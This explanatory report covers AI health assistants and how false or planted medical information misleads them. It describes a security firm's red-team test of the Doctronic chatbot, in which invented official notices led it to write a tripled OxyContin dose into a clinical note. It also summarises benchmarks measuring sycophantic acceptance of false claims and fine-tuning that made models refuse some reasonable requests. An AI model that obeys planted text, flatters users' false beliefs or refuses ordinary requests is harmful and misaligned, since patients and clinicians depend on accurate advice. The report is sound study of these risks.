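# AI health assistants and clinical decisions: how authoritative-looking medical information misleads, and what can prevent it

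## From a chat to a clinical decision

An AI health assistant is software that uses a language model to answer medical questions, summarize records, draft notes or recommend care. Some are for patients and others are for clinicians. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a passage plausibly, a fragment of a word at a time. Further training turns the model into a chatbot like OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, which can explain a blood test, list possible causes of a symptom or turn a conversation into a clinical note, usually in the language a clinician would use.

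### Products and use

OpenAI and Anthropic both entered health care in the second week of January 2026. On 7 January OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, which lets members of the public connect their medical records and fitness apps to the chatbot. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), the product supports care from clinicians and is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". A day later OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Healthcare, a version for hospitals, and named Boston Children's Hospital and Cedars-Sinai among the early customers (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic followed on 11 January with Claude for Healthcare. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare and expands life science features* that Anthropic had also partnered with the startup HealthEx to let patients ask Claude about their electronic records.

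On 23 July OpenAI began opening its patient product to adults across the United States, on free and paid plans. It also began letting users allow ChatGPT to draw on their connected records in any conversation, because more than 70% of early testers' health conversations had taken place outside the separate health area (OpenAI, *Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026).

In January, *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), OpenAI's own analysis of ChatGPT conversations, reported that more than 5% of all messages were about health care, with over 40 million people asking about it every day. In the United States, seven in ten of these conversations took place before 8am or after 5pm, when most clinics are shut. OpenAI's count of people asking each week rose from 230 million in January to more than 300 million by July.

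Clinicians also use the technology heavily, though survey estimates differ. The headline figure in the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) is 81%, which covers "awareness or use". Of the 1,342 physicians who answered the question, 72% had at least one AI tool in their practice, up from 48% in 2024, and a further 9% did not know which tools their practice offered. The most common use was summarizing research and standards of care (39%), followed by writing discharge instructions, care plans and progress notes (30%) and summarizing patients' charts (28%). Only 17% used AI to assist diagnosis. *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) reported a higher figure in November from a West Health-Gallup survey of 1,007 clinicians, of whom 89% had used AI for work in the past year and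 20% had had any formal training in it. The surveys used different questions, so the gap between 72% and 89% is poor evidence of growth.

Usage logs are stronger evidence than surveys. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* describes a JAMA study of OpenEvidence, a service that answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature. OpenEvidence had 355 active users in January 2024 and 703,265 in June 2026, each sending about 40 queries a month. A third of physicians' queries concerned treatment and management. OpenEvidence supplied the data and employs three of the co-authors, which is a reason to be somewhat careful with the interpretation, though less so with the counts.

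People have good reasons to use these tools. Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, encourages patients to consult them because care is hard to afford and hard to get. He says in KIOS's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* that their advice is "substantially better than nothing".

### The source

A piece of medical information passes through five steps. It starts in a source (a patient, a record or a guideline), enters a model, comes out in a document, reaches a reader and ends in a decision. In an invented case, a 58-year-old woman asks an AI health assistant why she feels dizzy whenever she stands up. Her record lists lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure, at 20 mg a day, but she stopped taking it in the spring. She mentions in passing that she takes ibuprofen every day for a bad knee. She does not mention that her stools have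 turned black, which can be a sign of bleeding in the stomach, because it has not occurred to her that this could be connected to her dizziness.

The source therefore already contains an error and an omission, though nobody has lied. OpenAI warns users that connected information may be incomplete or out of date, and that a medication may stay on the list after the patient has stopped it. It is harder to warn users about details they leave out. Andrew Bean, who studies AI systems at Oxford, told NPR about two people in an experiment who were describing the same emergency. One wrote of "the worst headache I've ever had", and the chatbot sent that person to the emergency room. It told the other, who left the phrase out, to take aspirin and stay at home. A doctor would have asked for the missing detail. Guidelines also cause errors, since the model may draw on an outdated edition or one written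 for different patients.

A source can also contain planted text, which is false or manipulative text that someone deliberately puts into material a model reads, such as a record, a retrieved document or a chat.

### The model

The model can introduce errors even when its source is perfect. A **hallucination** is a statement in the output that the source material or the facts do not support. If the assistant's note on the dizzy woman includes "no black stools" when the subject never came up, that is a hallucination. It is dangerous because notes of this kind very often contain such a line, and a physician will take it to mean that somebody asked. An **omission** is clinically relevant information that the output should contain but does not. An example would be leaving out the ibuprofen, which can cause stomach bleeding. Omissions are harder to catch because they give the reader no sentence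 to question.

**Sycophancy** is a model's tendency to go along with a user's request or claim even when it has the knowledge to reject it. If the woman writes that she is sure it is only the heat, a sycophantic model agrees with her. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) summarizes the research on its causes. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate answers that match their expectations above accurate ones, so chatbots learn to favor answers that match users' expectations.

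Okumura's own experiment shows a subtler form of it. He gave four current models descriptions of a correlation that was too weak to establish a cause. The models avoided a causal claim in 92% to 100% of trials when the question had an academic framing, but in only 7% to 18% when it asked for practical recommendations based on the same data. A one-sentence request to reconsider the causal relationships restored the caution in at least 71% of cases, so the models were capable of it. The scenarios concerned business, so the percentages should not be applied to medicine. But a patient who asks what to do is also asking for a practical recommendation, and may get an answer without the caveats that a differently worded question would have produced.

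Planted text works because a language model has no formal way to tell data from instructions. Conventional software can keep the two separate. For example, when a hospital program looks up a patient in a database, it can send the command separately from the patient's name, so that the database will not execute the name whatever characters it contains. A language model receives the developer's standing instructions, the patient's message, the pages of the record and any retrieved document as one sequence of word fragments, and computes its continuation from the whole sequence. Markers show where a user's message begins or a document ends, and developers train models to give the standing instructions more weight than a document. This training makes a model less likely to follow a command planted in a medical record, but does not guarantee that it won't.

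**Prompt injection** is the use of planted text to change a model's output, either through instructions or through misleading information. The text might tell the model to leave allergies out of the summary. A fabricated study reporting that a drug is safe in pregnancy may also change the output, and a filter that searches for commands will miss it because it contains none.

### The document

What the model produces often takes the form of a SOAP note, the standard clinical note, whose name comes from the initials of its four parts. An assistant might write this one for the woman's physician, using readings from her blood-pressure cuff at home:

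| Part | What belongs in it | The invented note |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | What the patient says | Dizzy on standing for one week. Takes lisinopril 20 mg daily. No black stools. |
| Objective | Examination and tests | Blood pressure 112/70 sitting, 88/58 standing (home cuff). |
| Assessment | The clinician's judgment of the cause | Low blood pressure on standing, probably due to lisinopril. |
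| Plan | What to do next | Halve lisinopril to 10 mg daily. Repeat readings in two weeks. |

The first two parts of the note hold findings and the last two hold judgments. This separation lets a second clinician who doubts the assessment go back to the findings and draw another conclusion, but it only works if the findings are what they appear to be. The note lists "Takes lisinopril 20 mg daily" among the things the patient said, but she never said it, and the model copied it from the record. Had the note read "record lists lisinopril, not confirmed with patient", most physicians would have asked her about it.

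A physician could not find the error from the note alone, because the note is internally consistent. The drug does lower blood pressure, the readings do fall, the assessment fits both, and the plan follows from the assessment. But the patient may be bleeding and needs a blood test that day. In a test of Doctronic, an AI health assistant, a false opioid dose reached a note of this type. Once this patient's note is in the record, it also becomes a source for the next summary, and the line about black stools will look like something a clinician established.

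Several features make such a document look authoritative, and vendors present some of them as advantages. One is professional format. OpenAI offers hospitals reusable templates for discharge summaries and clinical letters, which save time but make false statements look as professional as true ones. Another is fluent prose. Fluency in clinical language is some evidence that a person has medical training. It is much weaker evidence of expertise in a model, which writes fluently about everything, even when its output is wrong.

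Citations make an answer look better supported. ChatGPT for Healthcare supplies titles, journals and publication dates so that clinicians can check sources quickly, which helps those who do. But a model can cite a paper that does not exist, a real paper that does not support the claim, or one that supports it for patients unlike the one being treated. The Spokesman-Review's *AI chatbots give misleading medical advice 50% of the time, study finds* describes a BMJ Open study of five popular chatbots. Their answers often sounded confident, but the researchers judged about half of them problematic, and no chatbot produced a complete and accurate reference list for any question. These chatbots were made for the general public, and a service that retrieves its papers from a medical database may well do better on references.

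Advertised accuracy is the last of these signs. In July, Ashley Alexander, OpenAI's vice president of health products, told reporters that its latest models recommend emergency care more than 99% of the time when they should, and avoid recommending it unnecessarily about as often. These figures, reported in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*, come from the company's own evaluations. Researchers at Mount Sinai had earlier found that 52% of emergency cases in their test received advice that was not urgent enough, but OpenAI said the result did not represent real use. Both figures can be correct for the cases they cover, but a reader cannot use either to determine whether a particular answer is right.

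### The reader and the decision

The remaining protection is a reader who checks the information. **Automation bias** is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it, and researchers described it well before language models existed. Okumura summarizes two reviews of the research. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) covered studies from aviation, medicine and the military. They distinguished complacency (relying on the automated system) from bias (adopting its advice unverified), and explained both by how people divide limited attention. People skip the check most often when they are busy with other things. Goddard and colleagues (2012) reviewed work centred on clinical decision support, the software that gives clinicians alerts and recommendations, and found that over-reliance could lead users to adopt incorrect judgments.

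Carelessness is only part of the explanation. Checking takes time, and when a tool is usually right, people can save that time without harm until the tool is wrong. Language models probably make this worse. Older software might show an alert and leave the clinician to work out the reason, whereas a chatbot gives the reason along with its recommendation, and Okumura notes that fluent explanations raise perceived credibility. Checking also requires some independent knowledge. In the OpenEvidence study, about 70% of surgeons' queries concerned non-surgical topics, where it is sensible for them to look things up but harder for them to spot a mistake.

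For the dizzy woman, the decision is a change of dose, and one question from her physician ("Are you still taking the lisinopril?") would correct the error. But many decisions involve no physician. A patient who asks a chatbot at eleven at night whether to go to hospital reads the answer and decides alone, and no note goes to anyone else.

How often an AI's answer changes what people do is hard to establish. Sostav's *75% врачей в России используют ИИ в работе* reports a poll of 650 Russian doctors in which 59% had reconsidered a decision at least once after consulting AI. The poll doesn't show whether reconsidering led to better decisions. In the United States, a Florida man is suing OpenAI over what he calls "extremely dangerous medical recommendations" from ChatGPT, which he says delayed his treatment for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Asked about the lawsuit, Alexander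 said it oversimplifies people's medical decisions to explain them by chatbots alone. She has a point, since a patient's decision also depends on cost, fear and whether a clinic is open, but a chatbot's answer can still be one cause of a delay.

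## A false opioid dose in a note written for a physician

Doctronic is a startup with a telehealth clinic in all 50 US states and a chatbot that answers the public's medical questions. In January 2026 it began a pilot in Utah, the first US state to let an AI system take part in renewing prescriptions. That same month, researchers at the security firm Mindgard tested the public chatbot and got it to write a false opioid dose into a SOAP note, the kind of document a physician would read before approving treatment.

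Mindgard published its findings in March. According to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds*, the researchers gave the chatbot invented official announcements, which it treated as updates to its medical knowledge. It then accepted the false claim that COVID-19 vaccines had been suspended, reclassified methamphetamine as an "unrestricted therapeutic", and took the standard dose of OxyContin to be 30 mg every 12 hours, triple the typical dose for most adults.

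OxyContin is a slow-release form of oxycodone, an opioid painkiller. If 30 mg is triple the typical dose, a patient taking it twice a day would get 60 mg a day instead of 20. Too much of an opioid can stop a person's breathing, and the danger is greatest for someone whose body is not used to the drug. Some patients with severe long-term pain do take 30 mg doses, and the tablets come in that strength. A physician would probably notice an extra zero at once, but could miss this error because they may have prescribed the same dose to another patient.

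### How the note hid the source

During the chat, it was clear that the dose came from the notice the user had supplied, but the note left out this source. The table traces the claim in simplified wording, and its last row describes what could happen if a clinic keeps the note.

| Stage | What it contains | Who seems to vouch for the dose |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | The user presents a notice of a new standard dose | The user, citing a regulator |
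| Model's reply | The standard dose is 30 mg every 12 hours | The AI health assistant |
| SOAP note | Recommends OxyContin 30 mg every 12 hours | The assistant, after assessing the patient |
| Record at a later visit | An earlier note recommends 30 mg every 12 hours | The clinic that holds the record |

The format of the note contributes to this. "My back hurts more than last month" belongs in the subjective part, where a physician will read it as the patient's own account. A claim about a drug's standard dose does not clearly belong there, because it is neither a symptom nor an event in the patient's life. The model uses the claim as background knowledge, as a physician uses pharmacology learned years earlier, and only the resulting dose appears in the note. Physicians do not normally cite a reference for a standard dose, so a missing citation does not alert the reader.

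In the invented case of the dizzy woman, her physician could have found the error by asking whether she still took her blood-pressure pills. Asking the patient would not work here, because a patient who supplied the notice, whether dishonestly or because they believed it, would confirm the dose. The physician would have to look up the dose elsewhere or read the original chat.

The problem would have been easy to find if the note had read "patient cites a regulatory notice giving 30 mg as the standard dose; notice not verified". According to MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot*, the researchers had made up both the notice and the regulatory body, so a physician who searched for either would have had good reason to stop.

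### Why a false standard is hard to notice

A patient who asks for more OxyContin gives a physician an obvious reason for caution. The physician will probably ask about pain, earlier prescriptions and other drugs, and may consider addiction. A note like Mindgard's contains no such request, and the patient appears to need ordinary treatment at the ordinary dose.

Physicians judge a dose partly by comparing it with the usual dose, and here the false claim was about the usual dose. A check by the chatbot itself would have the same problem. If the model reviewed its own note in the same conversation, it might well compare 30 mg with the false standard of 30 mg and find nothing wrong. A check against a separate drug database would avoid this problem, because a user's message cannot change the database.

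Many physicians know the usual dose of OxyContin from memory and would catch the error without checking a database. The example is alarming, but physicians are less likely to catch a false standard dose for a drug they seldom prescribe.

### How a stored note can repeat the claim

Most of Mindgard's manipulations affected only the session in which they took place, according to SC Media's *Healthcare AI vulnerable to prompt injection, security experts warn*, which summarizes reporting by The Register. However, the researchers found that they could make changes persist through SOAP notes, which remain after the chat ends.

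Suppose the patient comes back a month later and the software loads the earlier note as history. The false dose is then in the model's input again without the notice that would reveal its origin, even if the user doesn't repeat the deception or remember it. The model may list 30 mg as the patient's existing dose, although nobody acted on the recommendation. A request for the drug would then look like a request to continue it, which physicians have less reason to question than a new prescription.

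Errors also become harder to correct, because a physician who fixes the second note leaves the first one in the record, where the next summary can pick it up. This sequence is an inference from how such systems use records, since none of the press accounts describes what happened to a false dose at a second visit. Mindgard reported that the error could persist, but nobody has measured how often it would mislead a later reader.

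### What Doctronic and Utah replied

According to the dates Mindgard gave Axios, it first wrote to Doctronic's support team on 23 January and received an automated message two days later saying the issue was resolved. On 27 January it told Doctronic that the flaws remained and that it planned to go public, and on 29 January Doctronic's support desk closed the ticket again. If those dates are right, Doctronic handled the report as a routine support request. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder and co-chief executive, told Axios that the company takes security research seriously and tests its own systems against attacks.

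Pavelle's most direct answer to the OxyContin finding was that Doctronic excludes controlled substances (drugs that the law restricts because people may abuse or become dependent on them) from all its programs, whatever appears in a chat or a note. Independent reporting supports this for Utah. Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026) reported on 7 January, more than two weeks before Mindgard's first message, that the service left out commonly abused pain drugs. The company therefore did not invent the rule in response to the test, and the rule is a good reason to think that nobody could have obtained OxyContin through the Utah pilot in this way.

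The exclusion does less to address the rest of the finding. It limits what Doctronic's own programs will prescribe, but Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026) notes that users can share the chatbot's recommendations with a physician, and an outside physician who reads the note is not bound by Doctronic's list. The chatbot also accepted a false premise about medicine, and such a premise could just as easily concern an ordinary drug. Pavelle came close to conceding this to MedCity News when he said that "you never know" about improper doses of permitted drugs. He added that he did not know of "a large black market for statins", the common cholesterol drugs. That addresses people who want drugs to sell or abuse, but not a patient who believes something false they have read about their own medicine.

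Doctronic also pointed out that a licensed physician reviews every prescription before authorizing it. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), a letter of 21 April to the state's medical licensing board, confirmed this for Utah's pilot, although later phases would relax the requirement. Review prevents a chatbot's text from becoming a prescription by itself, but the physician's judgment depends on the information in front of them, and Mindgard's finding concerns that information. Thomas Savage, a physician employed by Doctronic, told MedCity News that he and his colleagues closely review the outputs of every patient interaction. They could find the invented notice if they read the whole conversation, but if they read only the note, they would need to recognize the wrong dose themselves.

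The strongest reply is that Mindgard tested a different system. Pavelle told MedCity News that the Utah version takes medications from the patient's medical records, can only renew what a clinician has already prescribed, and checks doses against external clinical databases. It also confirms earlier prescriptions in a state database and is limited to a list of 190 drugs. He said the chatbot cannot change the code that enforces these limits. If the system works as he describes, the dose on a renewal comes from the record of an earlier prescription, and a chatbot error about the standard dose would not change it. This is a much better safeguard than training a model to reject suspicious input.

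Checking the dose against a database would still leave some decisions that depend on the conversation. Before it recommends a renewal, the Utah system must ask about new side effects and whether the drug is still working. A database can confirm that a patient received 20 mg last time, but not that the patient has since begun to faint. A model that had accepted a false claim about side effects might recommend a renewal that it should have passed to a physician, even though every check on the dose would succeed.

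Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-chief executive, described another safeguard to MedCity News. A second AI layer, which the company calls a "guardian," monitors conversations for risky behavior or emergencies and can intervene. Mindgard's test provides evidence about how well this layer works only if the guardian was running on the public chatbot in January, and in that case it did not stop Mindgard.

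Pavelle also argued that the researchers had shown only that a chatbot will write unsafe text in a single session, a known property of language models, and that their text changed nothing for other users. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, agreed that the weakness is general and called the result "more of an indictment of the entire industry". Pavelle is right that nothing in the reports suggests an effect on other patients. But the stored note is a problem for the patient whose record contains it, and a company that lets the model write notes for physicians can't excuse the weakness by saying it was already known.

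The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy responded to the Mindgard report on its public page about the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. It wrote that the report identified potential vulnerabilities "under adversarial usage", that the pilot's guardrails substantially limit the likelihood of harm to "typical users", and that hard stops prevent unauthorized dispensing of controlled substances. About three months into the pilot, the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. This response is reasonable for typical users, but a security test examines what can happen when someone uses the system in atypical ways.

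The cybersecurity duties listed in the contract also do not address this kind of attack very directly. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires protections against data leaks, separate systems for testing and live use, and checks that nobody has altered the software. Mindgard's researchers gave false information to a program that was running as designed. They did not need to steal data or alter the software, so it would have passed an integrity check. The agreement also includes a broader duty to update protections against emerging threats, and it refers to Doctronic's own safety protocol for further safeguards.

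### The limits of the test, and what has happened since

Mindgard did not test whether a physician would approve the dose in the note. Nobody issued a prescription, and the researchers did not examine the Utah version. Garraghan told MedCity News that his firm could not confirm or rule out that Doctronic runs a separate version. The Next Web's *Utah let AI prescribe medicine* (2026), a commentary from April, called the difference between the two systems reassuring but not conclusive, which seems fair. It also cites Doctronic's figure of 99.2% agreement with clinicians' treatment plans across 500 urgent-care cases. That figure does not rebut Mindgard's findings either, because agreement on ordinary cases does not show how a system responds to someone trying to mislead it.

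Mindgard also has a commercial interest in finding alarming flaws in a prominent medical product, since it sells tools for finding vulnerabilities in AI systems. This is a reason to discount the claim by Aaron Portnoy, its chief product officer, that these targets were among the easiest he had broken in his career. It is a weaker reason to doubt the result itself, because Doctronic disputed the result's importance but did not deny that the chatbot had produced the text. A single demonstration shows that the failure can happen but not how often, and the press accounts do not report how many attempts failed.

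As of early October 2026, neither the press coverage nor Utah's published updates mention a fix to the public chatbot or an independent retest of it. The state has done more to check the pilot. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, an undated presentation to the medical board, lists an independent evaluation as "initiated" and mentions outside validation of Doctronic's reported data. In June the state's AI office told Reason that it was exploring a role for third-party auditors, and in October KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reported that third-party evaluators would help oversee an expanded set of health pilots. Validating a company's data does not test its chatbot against attack, and Utah has not published results from either kind of work. For now, the pilot still relies on human reviewers. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges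 intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported in October that a physician must approve each recommended renewal before it reaches a pharmacy.

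## Models that accept false statements in medical records

Mindgard tested a single chatbot. Other researchers have measured how common such failures are by inserting false medical statements into the text that language models read and counting how often the models accept them. In these experiments, a model accepts a statement if its output repeats the statement as fact or reaches a conclusion that depends on it.

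### Discharge notes and social media posts

The largest of these experiments, by Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai's medical school in New York, appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. According to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, they took real discharge summaries, the documents that hospitals write when patients go home, and added one fabricated recommendation to each. They also used common health myths from Reddit and 300 short patient cases written by physicians. One altered summary advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed esophagus to drink cold milk, and several models treated this as ordinary medical guidance.

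According to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation*, the team gave the models each prompt once in neutral wording and ten more times with a named logical fallacy. HealthExec and a summary from the University of Nebraska Medical Center both report 20 models and more than 3.4 million prompts. Mount Sinai's announcement reports nine models and more than a million prompts, so it may describe only part of the study.

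The models accepted about 32% of the false material overall, and errors in discharge notes misled them more often than errors in social media conversations, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). Eyal Klang, one of the study's senior authors, concluded in Mount Sinai's announcement that a claim's wording influences these models more than its truth does.

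The comparison supports him only in part, because the notes and the posts differed in content as well as form. The Reddit myths were common, and models have probably been trained on many articles debunking them. The researchers invented the recommendations in the discharge notes, so the models had no similar articles to learn from. Some of the gap may reflect how familiar the myths were.

The fallacy prompts are better evidence of how wording affects acceptance, because they presented the same claim in different ways. *Accessing LLM vulnerability to medical misinformation* reports that appeals to authority and slippery-slope arguments made models more likely to accept false claims, while most other fallacies made them less likely to. Larger models tended to accept fewer false claims, though there were exceptions.

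In an earlier study, Omar and colleagues (*Communications Medicine*, 2025) put one invented clinical detail into each patient case. *What the model knows but does not say* (Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models elaborated on the false detail in 50% to 82% of cases. If a case mentions a blood test that does not exist, for example, a model might not only repeat the detail but also explain what the abnormal result means and recommend a treatment for it. The reader then sees several false statements that support each other.

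### Requests that contradict what a model knows

In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested models on facts the models had learned, so that ignorance could not explain why they accepted false statements. The researchers' earlier work had shown that all five models could match the brand names of common drugs to their generic names almost perfectly. They then asked the models to write false information that treated a drug's two names as different drugs. A patient could make such a request innocently, for instance by asking why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, which is a brand of acetaminophen.

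GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 requests. Llama3-8B, a small model from Meta, complied with 47. Even the most resistant model, the larger Llama3-70B, rejected only 21.

Chen and colleagues attribute this to sycophancy that comes from training models to be helpful. Such training mostly changes how a model responds and adds little knowledge, so a model can learn to fulfill a request even when it knows a fact that is a good reason to refuse.

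The results of small changes to the prompt support this account. When the researchers told the models that they could refuse, GPT-4o rejected 31 of the 50 requests and GPT-4 rejected 32. When the researchers also prompted them to recall the relevant facts, each rejected 47 and gave the correct reason. But permission to refuse is also a hint that something is wrong with the request, and a model that follows hints might refuse for that reason alone. This may have happened with Llama3-8B, which rejected 33 requests without giving the correct reason.

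Further training had a larger effect. Chen and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on 300 illogical drug requests paired with refusals, then tested it on illogical requests about cancer drugs that were not in the training data. It rejected all 100 requests, up from 12 before the training, and gave the correct reason for 79. It also failed to comply with 5 of 20 reasonable requests, and Llama3-8B failed on 8 of 20 after the same training. A health assistant that did not comply with a quarter of reasonable requests would be hard to use, though the researchers consider the results a successful balance.

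Models' tendency to be helpful doesn't fully explain why they accept false statements in discharge notes. A patient who asks why one drug is safer than another wants a particular answer, but a false statement in a hospital record contains no request. To explain why models accept the statement, researchers need to vary the statement itself.

### How the apparent source changes the answer

*MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions for comparing models, that tests whether they accept false medical statements. Its 10,932 multiple-choice questions are drawn mostly from medical exams. A model answers each question twice, first in its original form and then with one added sentence that falsely supports a wrong option. The main measure is the **attack success rate**, the share of initially correct answers, including lucky guesses, that become wrong.

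The researchers tested 11 configurations, running some models at two levels of reasoning effort. Average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0%, and the average attack success rate was 51.5%. On average, a model answers about 71 of 100 questions correctly without the added sentence. With it, the model gets about 37 of those 71 wrong, but also corrects a few answers it had wrong before.

Some of the false sentences stated their claim as fact, while others attributed it to an authority, such as a guideline or a senior physician, or to the patient. The table gives the attack success rate for each type, with commercial models at the higher of the two reasoning settings.

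| Model | Accuracy on original questions | All false sentences | Plain fact | Authority | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 81.3% | 36.1% | 55.1% | 47.1% | 6.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 75.6% | 39.9% | 58.2% | 49.6% | 12.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 83.5% | 65.0% | 84.6% | 94.1% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open) | 47.0% | 65.1% | 74.1% | 77.3% | 43.3% |
| MedGemma 27B (open, medical) | 49.7% | 65.1% | 75.4% | 80.9% | 38.0% |

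All five models resisted a claim much better when it came from the patient. Averaged over the 11 configurations, the rate was 18.5% for patients' claims, 65.2% for plain statements and 69.5% for claims from an authority. The gap remained when Zhou and colleagues rotated the attributions on a sample of 600 questions, so it did not depend on which questions received each attribution. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, lost 15.7% of its correct answers to patients' claims and 87.8% to claims from an authority. This comparison is stronger evidence than the one between discharge notes and Reddit posts, because the question and the wrong answer stayed the same.

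On average, false claims attributed to an authority misled models slightly more often than false claims with no source. But GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, at the settings in the table, were misled more often by the claims with no source, so a false claim evidently does not need an official source to mislead a model.

This is relevant to the Doctronic note, in which a claim from an invented regulator became an unsourced recommendation. Models did very poorly on both kinds of claim in MedMisBench. The results suggest that attributing the dose to the patient, besides alerting a physician, might make the next model less likely to rely on it. The effect could be smaller than the table implies, though, because Zhou and colleagues did not test claims from a patient who cites an authority.

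Models probably accept clinical wording as true because the guidelines and hospital protocols in their training data mostly contain true statements, so treating similar text as true is usually correct. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* also cites work by Markowitz and Hancock, which found that language models are more likely than people to assume a statement is true.

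The content of the claim also mattered. Sentences succeeded most often when they invented an exception to normal treatment, such as a reason not to give a drug (64.1% of the time), or a false numerical threshold (60.9%). Sentences that drew attention to an irrelevant detail of the case succeeded only 20.9% of the time. A false rule is harder to reject because it changes how the model interprets the other facts. If a model accepts that a normal potassium level is dangerously high, it will choose the wrong treatment even if the rest of its reasoning is correct.

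Longer reasoning does not reliably help models resist false statements in medical records. With more reasoning effort, the attack success rate fell from 39.6% to 36.1% for GPT-5.4 and from 42.6% to 39.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But it rose from 61.7% to 65.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 37.5% to 54.0% for the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, even though Flash-Lite answered more of the original questions correctly with more reasoning.

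Contrary evidence helped much more. In a second version of the test, the model received a false sentence for each wrong option and a true one for the correct option. The average attack success rate fell to 18.7%, and the rate for GPT-5.4 at the higher setting was 4.2%. Real records often contain something that contradicts an error, so the single-sentence test is close to a worst case for commercial models. MedGemma still lost 52.0% of its correct answers, and its medical training gave it no visible advantage in either version of the test.

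The design is open to a fair objection, because the facts in an exam question are normally true and a student who ignored a stated hospital protocol would expect to lose marks. A model that follows the added sentence may therefore be doing what exam questions normally require. Reviewers with clinical training also found the added sentence clearly false in only 65 of the 89 items they examined. These reviewers did not take the test themselves, so it is not known how many physicians would have changed their answers.

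The models' ability to recognize the problem weakens this objection. In *The Model Knows Better*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) took cases in which planted text had changed a system's decision and asked the same model to check that text separately against the patient's findings. The model rejected the text in 84% to 89% of these cases. As with the drug names, the models could usually identify the false claim but did not do so while answering the question.

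### Why a successful injection is not the same as harm

Omar and Zhou and their colleagues measured the effect of false statements, but an attacker can also write text specifically to change a recommendation. In December 2025 *JAMA Network Open* published a test by Lee and colleagues of such attacks on commercial models that gave medical advice. The planted text included fabricated studies and guidelines, according to Sakib and colleagues. Hauke and colleagues report that the attacks succeeded in 94.4% of trials, and in 91.7% of the dialogues where the advice could do extreme harm, such as recommending that a pregnant patient take thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects. Flagship models with stronger safety measures still failed in 80% to 100% of cases.

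An injection counts as successful here if the model gives the output the attacker wanted, even if this causes little harm. For example, planted text can make a model add an invented reference to otherwise correct advice, and the patient still gets the right treatment. Harm can also occur when an injection fails. On MedMisBench, 51.5% of initially correct answers became wrong, with 45.4% changing to the option that the false sentence supported and 6.1% changing to another wrong answer.

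Zhou and colleagues also asked 14 clinicians, clinical students and clinical researchers to judge how harmful the answers were. Of 89 answers from GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 34 (38.2%) were wrong, relied on the false claim and could cause serious harm. Another 41 were wrong with low or moderate potential for harm, and only 5 were correct and rejected the claim. The sample consisted mostly of wrong answers, so 38.2% is not the rate of serious harm across all answers. When two reviewers disagreed about an answer, Zhou and colleagues used the more cautious judgment. If both reviewers had to agree on the worst category, the figure would be 20.2%.

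Lee, Jang and Choi (2026), in *MPIB*, built their benchmark around the severity of harm. Of its 9,697 cases, 1,226 contain an attack, and most of the others test whether models handle ordinary or unclear questions properly. The planted text is either in the user's message or in a retrieved document, such as a falsified guideline update. Another language model rates the potential harm of each answer on a scale from 0 to 4. From these ratings MPIB derives two measures:

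- The attack success rate, written ASR₂, is the share of answers rated 2 or higher, meaning moderate harm or worse.
- The clinical harm event rate, written CHER₃, is the share rated 3 or higher, meaning severe harm.

The name of the first measure is misleading. Both measures are thresholds on the same scale, and neither records whether the model obeyed the planted text. MPIB therefore can't compare obedience with harm directly, but it does show how much an "attack success rate" can conceal. Three of the 13 models had exactly the same rate when the planted text was in a retrieved document:

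| Model | Moderate harm or worse (ASR₂) | Severe harm (CHER₃) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 59.4% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 59.4% | 37.5% |
| BioMistral-7B | 59.4% | 39.1% |

The models are equally vulnerable by the first measure, but two of them produced severely harmful answers more than 20 times as often as Qwen-2.5-32B. Qwen-2.5-32B's rate of severe harm rose from 1.6% to 68.7% when the planted text was in the user's message instead. Lee and colleagues explain that text placed there contained explicit commands, which more often led to concrete decisions about treatment, dosing or urgency.

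These figures are less precise than they look. The percentages imply 64 test cases with planted text in a document, so Qwen's 1.6% represents one answer. The rating model also failed to produce a usable rating in about 27% of its judgments on attacks, and Lee and colleagues counted each failure as the worst outcome. Qwen's result can include at most one such failure, but the other two models' results could include several, which would exaggerate the gap. Other rating models agreed with the original on whether an answer was severely harmful in only 75% to 79% of cases with planted text in a document. The finding that attacks can succeed equally often but cause very different levels of harm is more reliable than the ranking of any model.

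### Warnings and newer models

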